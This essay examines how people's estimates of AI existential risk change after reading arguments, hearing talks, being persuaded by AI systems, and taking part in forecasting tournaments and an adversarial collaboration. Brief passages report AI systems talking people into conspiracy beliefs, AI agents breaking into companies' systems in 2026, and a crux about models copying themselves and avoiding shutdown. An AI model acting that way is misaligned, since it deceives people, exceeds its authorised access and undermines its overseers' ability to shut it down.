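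The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example through catastrophic new tools or events that move too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent, including the basic case, ranked lower. With only about 45 readers for each text, a few different answers could have changed the order. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a larger test, with 1,063 respondents, of how well different messages could mobilise people to act. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The unpopularity of extinction warnings is hardly evidence against them, because people tend to avoid thinking about death and would probably dislike such a warning whether or not it was correct.

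### The appeal to expert opinion

The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective text at raising estimates. This interested Grace because people constantly cite expert opinion to justify concern about AI. The result may reflect appropriate deference to experts rather than indifference to their views. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction, while the median participant's estimate was 11%. As readers soon pointed out, someone who starts above 5% and trusts experts should lower their estimate.

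The same survey can make listeners more or less worried, depending on which summary figure they hear and where they started. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% but the mean was about 16%, so a text that used the mean would have given the median participant a reason to raise their estimate. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* proposed a better test, which would quote named experts with more extreme views, such as Hinton and Bengio, and use LeCun as a control.

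### What people find compelling

Participants rated the text about music the third most compelling of the eleven. Grace saw this as evidence against the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can recognise this. The differences were smaller than the ranking suggests, since every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, but she would presumably have expected an irrelevant text to come last.

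A LessWrong reader offered a more charitable explanation, which is that the control text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. This reader would also have rated it highly, but not as an argument for existential risk. Participants' probability estimates fit this explanation, because the control was the third worst text at raising them. Many participants may have agreed with the text and seen that it gave them no reason to fear AI.

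On either explanation, feeling convinced is a poor guide to whether an argument supports its conclusion. If Grace is right, people can feel convinced by an irrelevant remark as well as by an argument. If the reader is right, people can feel convinced because of whichever claim in the text is easiest to believe. Arguments for AI risk contain many easy claims, such as that companies compete, and so do arguments against it, such as that engineers fix the faults they find. Someone can agree with these claims and feel they have accepted the conclusion, even though the difficult step was a different one. It may help to complete the sentence "I am now convinced that..." in writing and check whether the ending is the conclusion or only a premise.

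Some answers are hard to explain. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut the probability of catastrophe from 26% to 0%. The polls slightly support the assumption behind Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness, that unsound arguments convince people about as often as sound ones. But an irrelevant text about music is much easier to reject than a skilful false argument, so the polls can't show how well people would resist such an argument.

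### An hour at Harvard

The people in the polls read a few lines, whereas an audience at Harvard in March 2026 spent about an hour on the subject. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talked for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of Kestin and Soares's surveys of the audience before and after the event.

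Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In all, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. Their confidence in their estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on average, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident went from 17% to 28%. The effect depended heavily on how much people had heard about the subject before:

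| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it. Confidence also rose most among those who had heard only a little, by 0.8 on the five-point scale. The fall among the experts comes from just two people.

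These changes are coarse because people chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who went from 59% to 61% counted as moving 20 points. The nine newcomers who moved went up by about 20 points each, or roughly one range. The choice of ranges may also have raised the starting figure. Only one of the seven covered anything below 5%, and four covered 40% or more, so if Young is right about buttons, the ranges made high answers seem normal. People were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

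The audience was self-selected, and people who give up an evening for a talk with that title aren't typical. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but, as the authors admit, can't eliminate it. The most serious limitation is the lack of a control group. After an hour with an equally capable sceptic, the same people might have moved just as far the other way.

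Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates, which a hasty reader might take for evidence about AI. In fact it compares two claims about the audience. One is that people who changed their answers had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, and the other is that they were equally likely to go either way:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The ratio unfairly favors the first claim, because that claim's figure of 29 in 35 comes from the results themselves. Even so, the audience clearly moved up. The ratio doesn't measure whether they were right to do so.

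### Better informed or overconfident

People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares treat this as evidence of belief updating, since attendees left feeling clearer about the risk. But an hour's exposure to the subject may instead have made newcomers overconfident.

Rising confidence doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because both predict it. People should become surer of their answer whether they have learned something or only think they have. The two rises were also only weakly correlated (0.29), and part of that link may come from the wording of the survey. The survey labelled the middle range "roughly a coin flip" and the lowest level of confidence "pure guess", so anyone who moves from a coin flip to "more likely than not" has a reason to stop calling the answer a guess.

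Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave similar estimates to people who knew little. If the arguments justified the 12-point rise they produced in newcomers, people who had already heard them should have arrived with estimates about 12 points higher than the newcomers', but they didn't. The groups differed only after the event, when people with less prior exposure tended to give higher estimates than people with more. One possible reason is that a first encounter with the arguments raises estimates, and objections, second thoughts or forgetting later lower them, in which case the newcomers raised their estimates too far.

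This is some evidence for overconfidence, but the groups may have started with similar estimates for another reason. People who know little about AI risk but still come to a talk about it are probably more worried than most people who know as little. If so, the newcomers' starting estimates were unusually high, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how the arguments affect people over time. A future study could settle much of this by asking newcomers for a third estimate some months later, after they had read a good sceptic's work.

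### Misjudging one's own understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used to study how people come to think they understand something better than they do. They asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. People overestimated themselves more about causal mechanisms than about facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence about mechanisms the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

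Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list several possible reasons people overestimate their understanding, one of which is that they mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. A public talk on AI risk could easily encourage that mistake. The audience learns what a capable system would do, which is gather money and allies. But someone asked to write down how a program on a rented server would get its first million dollars, and what it would do next, might manage only a few steps. A sceptical talk can have the same effect. Its audience may feel certain that customers will reject dangerous systems until someone asks how a customer would recognise one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains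 the material.

Kestin and Soares could have tested for this illusion by asking half the audience to write an explanation before the second survey. If their confidence had fallen back to its starting level, the rise would look like an illusion. If it had held up, Kestin and Soares's interpretation would be more convincing. Readers can test themselves the same way by writing an explanation and checking whether their confidence drops.

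Trying to write an explanation also seems to make people more willing to listen to those who know more, even on other topics. Meyers and colleagues found that people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had tried and failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more after hearing a consensus of professional economists than after hearing the same consensus from the public. This happened even when they had tried to explain something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off.

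A second body of research links overestimating one's knowledge to rejecting scientific consensus. In 2022 Nick Light and colleagues published a study of attitudes on eight issues, including vaccination, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* reports that, in general, the further people's attitudes were from the scientific consensus, the more they thought they knew and the less they actually knew. Both people who worry about AI and those who are sceptical of the risk may be tempted to quote this finding against confident opponents.

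Neither use is fair, because the study measured how far people were from a consensus, and there is no consensus on AI risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% is far from LeCun's estimate but close to Geoffrey Irving's.

Measuring people's knowledge would also be harder. Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) raises the worry that such research is circular, since rejecting the consensus doesn't prove ignorance. Researchers can avoid this by testing knowledge separately, with factual questions whose answers nobody disputes. On AI, such questions could cover how engineers train a neural network, but not whether the training is likely to give a system dangerous goals, because that is what people disagree about.

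Light's team didn't find this pattern for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang, even though there is a consensus on each. Light suggests that people may not think much about their own knowledge of an issue when they know their political or religious group feels strongly about it. If opinion on AI risk divides along party lines, the pattern may not appear there either.

*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links extreme attitudes towards science with high confidence in one's understanding of it, even when that confidence isn't justified. This result doesn't depend on a consensus. If the same is true of AI, people who are sure of catastrophe and people who are sure of safety should both feel unusually well informed, so that feeling wouldn't help anyone decide which group is right.

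### Persuasion by AI systems

Experiments on persuasion give stronger evidence that a more persuasive argument is not always more accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, a conversation with an elite debater raised people's agreement with the position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with an AI system raised it by about 13 points.

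The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners could barely tell them apart. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05.

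Hackenburg and colleagues didn't assign some persuaders to be accurate and others to be inaccurate, so they can't be sure that false claims cause as much persuasion as true ones. But they cite studies in which AI systems talked people into conspiracy beliefs and others in which AI systems talked people out of them, so the success of AI persuasion can't depend very closely on whether the claims are true. None of the ten policy positions was about AI risk. The results imply that the persuasiveness of a case is weak evidence that it is true, not that persuasive cases are usually false.

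Long and dense material therefore deserves more caution. A three-hour podcast or a thick book contains more claims than anyone will check, and people may come away impressed by the quantity. Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous is in much the same position as the people in these experiments. The chatbot may be accurate, but the feeling of having learned a lot doesn't show that it was, because inaccurate claims produced that feeling just as strongly in the experiments. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also warns that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

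Most of the persuasion also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their opinions again. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

### Handling a first reaction

A reader who has just met a striking argument about AI risk should find the best reply before changing her credence. In the first AI Impacts poll, the counterarguments came last and people's credence fell. At Harvard, an advocate of the argument was there to answer objections, and people's credence rose. The two studies differ in many other ways, but in both, people moved towards the side they heard from last. A reader who stops after one reply has also heard from one side last, so she should keep reading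 each side's answers to the other until they are repeating themselves. The reply should come from someone who believes it, because advocates often choose weak objections to their own case.

It also helps to wait a few weeks. Someone who expects to be less worried in a month, only because the impression will have faded, has a reason to be less worried now. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so an opinion can fade without being mistaken. They can guard against this by writing down at the time which claim changed their mind, and later checking whether it is true and whether it still seems to matter.

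Until then she should discount the first shift. No experiment has established by how much, but at Harvard the people who already knew a great deal moved about a quarter as far as the newcomers, so she could start by moving roughly a quarter of the way. If a talk makes her want to go from 10% to 30%, she would say 15% for now. If a funny article makes her want to go from 10% to 2%, she would say 8%. She has to apply the same discount in both directions, or she will be protecting the opinion she already had. The discount is for impressions, and she needn't apply it to facts she can check. If she learns that a crucial quotation was invented, or sees an AI system do something she had thought impossible, she can change her mind by the full amount at once.

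## Forecasting tournaments and structured debate between forecasters and experts

The Harvard audience spent about an hour on the arguments, and the people in the AI Impacts polls spent a few minutes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave 169 people four months to debate opponents and paid them for arguing well. Eighty were experts on threats to humanity, and 89 were *superforecasters*, generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The two groups disagreed about AI both before and after the debates.

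### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some would be answered within about two years, and others not until 2100. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast. They wanted to know whether these skills could be an early sign of who forecasts the distant future reliably.

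| AI causes this by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' estimates for nuclear war were much closer. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was much more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

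Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so they probably saw the world as more dangerous in general. Another part concerns timing. When superforecasters assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction, to at least 1.5%. That is half the experts' figure, which didn't assume any arrival date.

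The institute recruited the experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they weren't a random sample of their professions. 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. There were 32 AI experts at the start, so if they dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, their median of 3% comes from about 16 people. That is still lower than the 5% that thousands of AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though the survey also counted permanent disempowerment, and the version most people answered had no end date.

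The institute also ran the public survey as part of this project, in which people gave far lower probabilities of extinction when they answered in the form "1 in X". An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the project's participants, because the experts had already thought through their opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

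### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that they were right than if they were patiently weighing faint clues about the future. On this explanation, participants did so more freely when no result would arrive in time to embarrass them. In support, the researchers note that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else would be about the long run.

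Extreme long-run forecasts also have an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. And people worried about AI may have overestimated others' worry only because they were in the minority. If everyone assumes that other people think much as they do, those with typical opinions will predict others' views better than those with unusual opinions, whoever is right about AI. For the same reason, it is only weak evidence for the sceptics that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source.

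Some participants blamed the format. One said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. He also said that most people's notes seemed hastily written. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. A third suspected that dividing people into experts and superforecasters encouraged them to defend their team. If they were right, better conditions should produce more agreement. The institute tested this the following year.

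### How accurate the forecasts have been

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of participants.

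On AI, both groups expected slower progress than there was, superforecasters especially. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
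| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022 superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

How much these four results favour the experts depends on how independent the results are. If they are fully independent, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected. If they amount to a single result, the ratio is nearer 3. Both figures compare views of how fast AI would improve over about three years, not views of how dangerous it will be.

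The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid technical change in general, an expectation that misled them about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

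Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They don't help with human extinction, because the first gives a probability of zero to anything that has never happened and the second has no trend to extend. A forecaster can therefore score respectably on short-run questions like these without showing any ability that matters for the long-run ones.

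### Why track records don't settle the dispute

The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a serious limitation for a non-specialist who hopes to choose between experts by their track records, as Goldman suggested. Track records only help with that choice if accurate people tend to hold different opinions from inaccurate ones. In the tournament, the most accurate quarter of participants held roughly the same range of opinions about extinction as the least accurate quarter. A reader therefore can't dismiss the risk by saying that good forecasters think it is tiny, or establish it by saying that the experts did better on AI benchmarks.

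The lack of correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions, because a modest relationship could exist without showing up. There were only 38 questions, and many turned out as nearly everyone expected, so luck accounts for a good deal of each person's score, which weakens any correlation. The institute hopes to learn more from the next questions, which resolve in 2030.

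The result also doesn't cover forecasters who didn't take part. One reader of the tournament's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and the forecasting site Metaculus had done exceptionally well in another competition, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that there were only a handful of such cases, that they were confounded by which communities the forecasters belonged to, and that people who already share the higher estimate are more likely to notice them.

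### How much weight superforecasters deserve on AI

Some people who work on AI risk think superforecasters' opinions about it should barely change anyone's credence. They argue that skill in predicting elections and wars doesn't carry over to AI, and that the benchmark forecasts show this. They also think superforecasters are less strictly selected than, for example, mathematicians, who can't succeed without being right about mathematics. Becoming a superforecaster takes good judgement on mostly geopolitical questions and the patience to answer a great many of them. When these critics have talked to superforecasters, they have often heard only that new technologies rarely cause extinction, with little sign that the superforecasters had considered why AI might be different.

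Benchmark forecasts from outside this tournament also support the first complaint. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark results between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Nearly all the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from short-term questions. In one large project that compared them with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

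A reasonable reply is that the basic case is mostly about things other than benchmarks, including how companies deploy AI, how governments respond, and how hard it is to kill everyone. Nobody has a tested record across all of those, and superforecasters probably know as much as AI researchers about how governments respond to a crisis. It is also rather circular to give someone's opinion no weight because he rejects arguments that one finds convincing. Most of the dispute is about which past cases resemble AI. Critics compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, while many superforecasters compare it to earlier technologies, and a critic who treats the superforecasters' comparison as a sign of ignorance is assuming that his own is correct.

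The benchmark results are a good reason to give less weight to superforecasters' predictions of how soon AI will acquire some ability, and a weaker reason to discount their forecasts of what happens afterwards. The results also weaken the sceptical argument that a good case for AI risk would have persuaded such careful people. Superforecasters were slow to raise their forecasts of AI progress even after a year of surprises, so they might also be slow to accept a sound argument about AI risk.

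### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The complaint that superforecasters don't know the arguments is easier to test. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and a version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

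Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organisers picked them from people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first members of this group.

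The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind, in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

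The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would leave fewer than a million people or an economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but AI systems hold all the power wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
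| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

Argument explains little of even the small movement in the table. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they changed their minds, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

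The groups disagreed about whether AI would kill most people, not only about whether it would kill everyone. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 1% chance.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one of these, that the groups hadn't engaged seriously or didn't understand each other. Both groups put in long hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Still, the sceptics may have missed part of the worried group's position. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the worried group, in describing its own position, first said that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics'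 account of that position left this out.

The second possible explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the gap, as the next part of the project showed.

Different expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, or that there would always be a long list of tasks for which it needed people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard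 it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or make people's lives very bad. The groups may still disagree about more than the date, because this question covers more kinds of harm as well as more time. A sceptic might be thinking mainly of widespread misery in 2700, while a worried participant is thinking of extinction in 2050. Still, many of these superforecasters do not consider the danger negligible, and one of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

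The fourth explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped lead both projects, adds in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that sceptics generally think the world is more resilient than the worried group does.

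The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. It is hard to know whether this is a real difference in how the two groups think. One commenter suggested that people who predict that things will carry on as before can point to history, while people who predict something unprecedented need a longer argument to explain why history won't repeat itself. Another asked whether the worried participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already accept. Nobody has tested this, although it would be fairly easy.

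### Questions that would change their minds

The project's main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's views of the main dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, most of which would have an answer by 2030. To measure how much a crux matters to someone, let C be the event it asks about and U an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The person's present estimate has to be the average of what they would think in each case:

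P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U if C doesn't happen)

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event, C, has a 20% chance of happening. If C happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her current estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). At least half the participants in each group had a question at least roughly this informative. By the project's measure, learning the answer to such a question is worth 5–10% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

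Readers can use the formula to check their own opinions. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5%, says he would raise it to 30% if AI systems began to evade their operators, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they will. His present estimate should be at least 15%, because half of 30% is 15%. Someone who puts the risk at 90% can make the same mistake if she expects ten years without incident and says that they would reassure her completely.

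One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would matter to the sceptics because they trusted demonstrations more than theory. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

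Even with 250 ideas to choose from, no single question could easily have done much better. Suppose two people agree on how likely C is. On average, each person's estimate after learning whether C happened will equal their current one, so the average gap between them can't shrink. A crux can therefore be expected to bring people closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, and the groups' expectations about events before 2030 didn't differ enough to explain much of their dispute.

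The groups also differed in which questions were most likely to change their minds. The worried participants' were mostly about research on making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that persuades one group may therefore not persuade the other. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI are often debated, but were unlikely to change either group's mind much.

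Another very informative question for each group was whether people on their own side would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal surprising new evidence, though some participants may just follow their friends. If they do, a whole group could move after one respected member did, and outsiders would mistake one person's change of mind for eleven independent ones.

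### What has happened since

None of the project's main cruxes had clearly resolved by early October 2026. The question about METR could resolve positively at any time, but negatively only when the deadline passes. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 showed some of the behaviour that worries people, but a break-in doesn't establish that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. People may also disagree about what counts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found the definitions confusing, and noted that one criterion would be much harder than the rest for a large model that needs special hardware, since the same job would take a team of human engineers.

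The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel to follow experts' predictions of AI progress over time. One of the tournament questions resolving in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

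Both groups underestimated AI progress in 2022, so readers should probably expect powerful AI sooner than those forecasts implied. It is less clear how much more they should fear extinction, because progress in AI abilities was a weak crux. As a rough guide, when the superforecasters assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk rose to somewhat more than 1.5%. A typical superforecaster who changed only their view of timing would therefore probably remain well below the worried group's 20%.

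### What an evening's reading can do

Someone who spends three hours reading about whether AI is dangerous may come away with a strong opinion. Raising an estimate of the risk from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25, and lowering it from 20% to 1% divides them by the same amount. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2, and the worried group's fell by a quarter. A reader whose odds change by a factor of 25 in three hours has either noticed something that 22 well-prepared people missed or reacted to a first impression, as many of the newcomers at Harvard probably did.

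A non-specialist can reasonably change his estimate more than the participants did. The organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had spent months on the tournament the year before, so they had already considered most of the arguments that are new to him. He should still be suspicious of how settled he feels afterwards, because people who read the same material for weeks ended up with estimates of 0.12% and 20%. At least one group must be badly wrong, and careful study didn't reveal the error to its members.

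In adversarial collaborations, scholars with clashing theories usually design a study together to test their competing predictions. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They found that personal conflicts were generally minor and the results were of high quality, though the projects took more effort at the start than ordinary collaborations. People arguing about AI have to settle for partial evidence, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction that would decide the question.

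Readers can find out in an evening where they disagree with other people about AI risk. They can ask themselves when they expect AI to far surpass humans, how likely such systems are to have dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well governments would respond. If their estimate of the risk depends mostly on the response of governments, they can read about how governments have handled other dangerous technologies instead of reading more about neural networks.

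## When someone says an AI risk argument is easily refuted

Newcomers to the subject often announce that the argument for AI risk is easily refuted. Anyone who says this is making three claims: the argument fails, it fails at the step he has named, and a non-specialist can see that it does. Suppose he gives the first claim a probability of 80%. If the argument does fail, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it fails at his step, and if so, a 30% chance that a non-specialist could tell. The whole claim then gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. (These figures are only illustrations.)

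Someone can consistently be 95% sure that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe but less sure of his objection to a particular argument for AI risk, because a catastrophe might fail to happen for reasons that have nothing to do with his objection. Superhuman AI might never arrive, or people might make it safe in time. But these two levels of confidence are easy to confuse. Someone who is sure that everything will be fine tends to accept the first objection he thinks of, and then to feel as sure of the objection as he was of the outcome.

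How easy an argument is to refute also depends on who is refuting it. LeCun may immediately see a flaw that a non-specialist can only accept on trust.

Even a refutation that is probably right leaves some risk. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers the possibility that superintelligent systems would converge on an objectively true morality, in which case the argument for AI risk fails. Nobody knows whether they would, so the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. A reader who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, and who thinks this refutation has a 70% chance of being right, should still put it at 3%. The paper treats the argument's conclusion as correct because the risk is above zero, but that standard is too generous, since even a risk of one in a trillion would meet it.

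### A flaw found in ten minutes

A reader may spot what looks like a fatal flaw ten minutes after first hearing the basic argument. The argument's defenders may have missed the flaw, they may have a reply the reader hasn't seen, or the reader may have misstated the argument.

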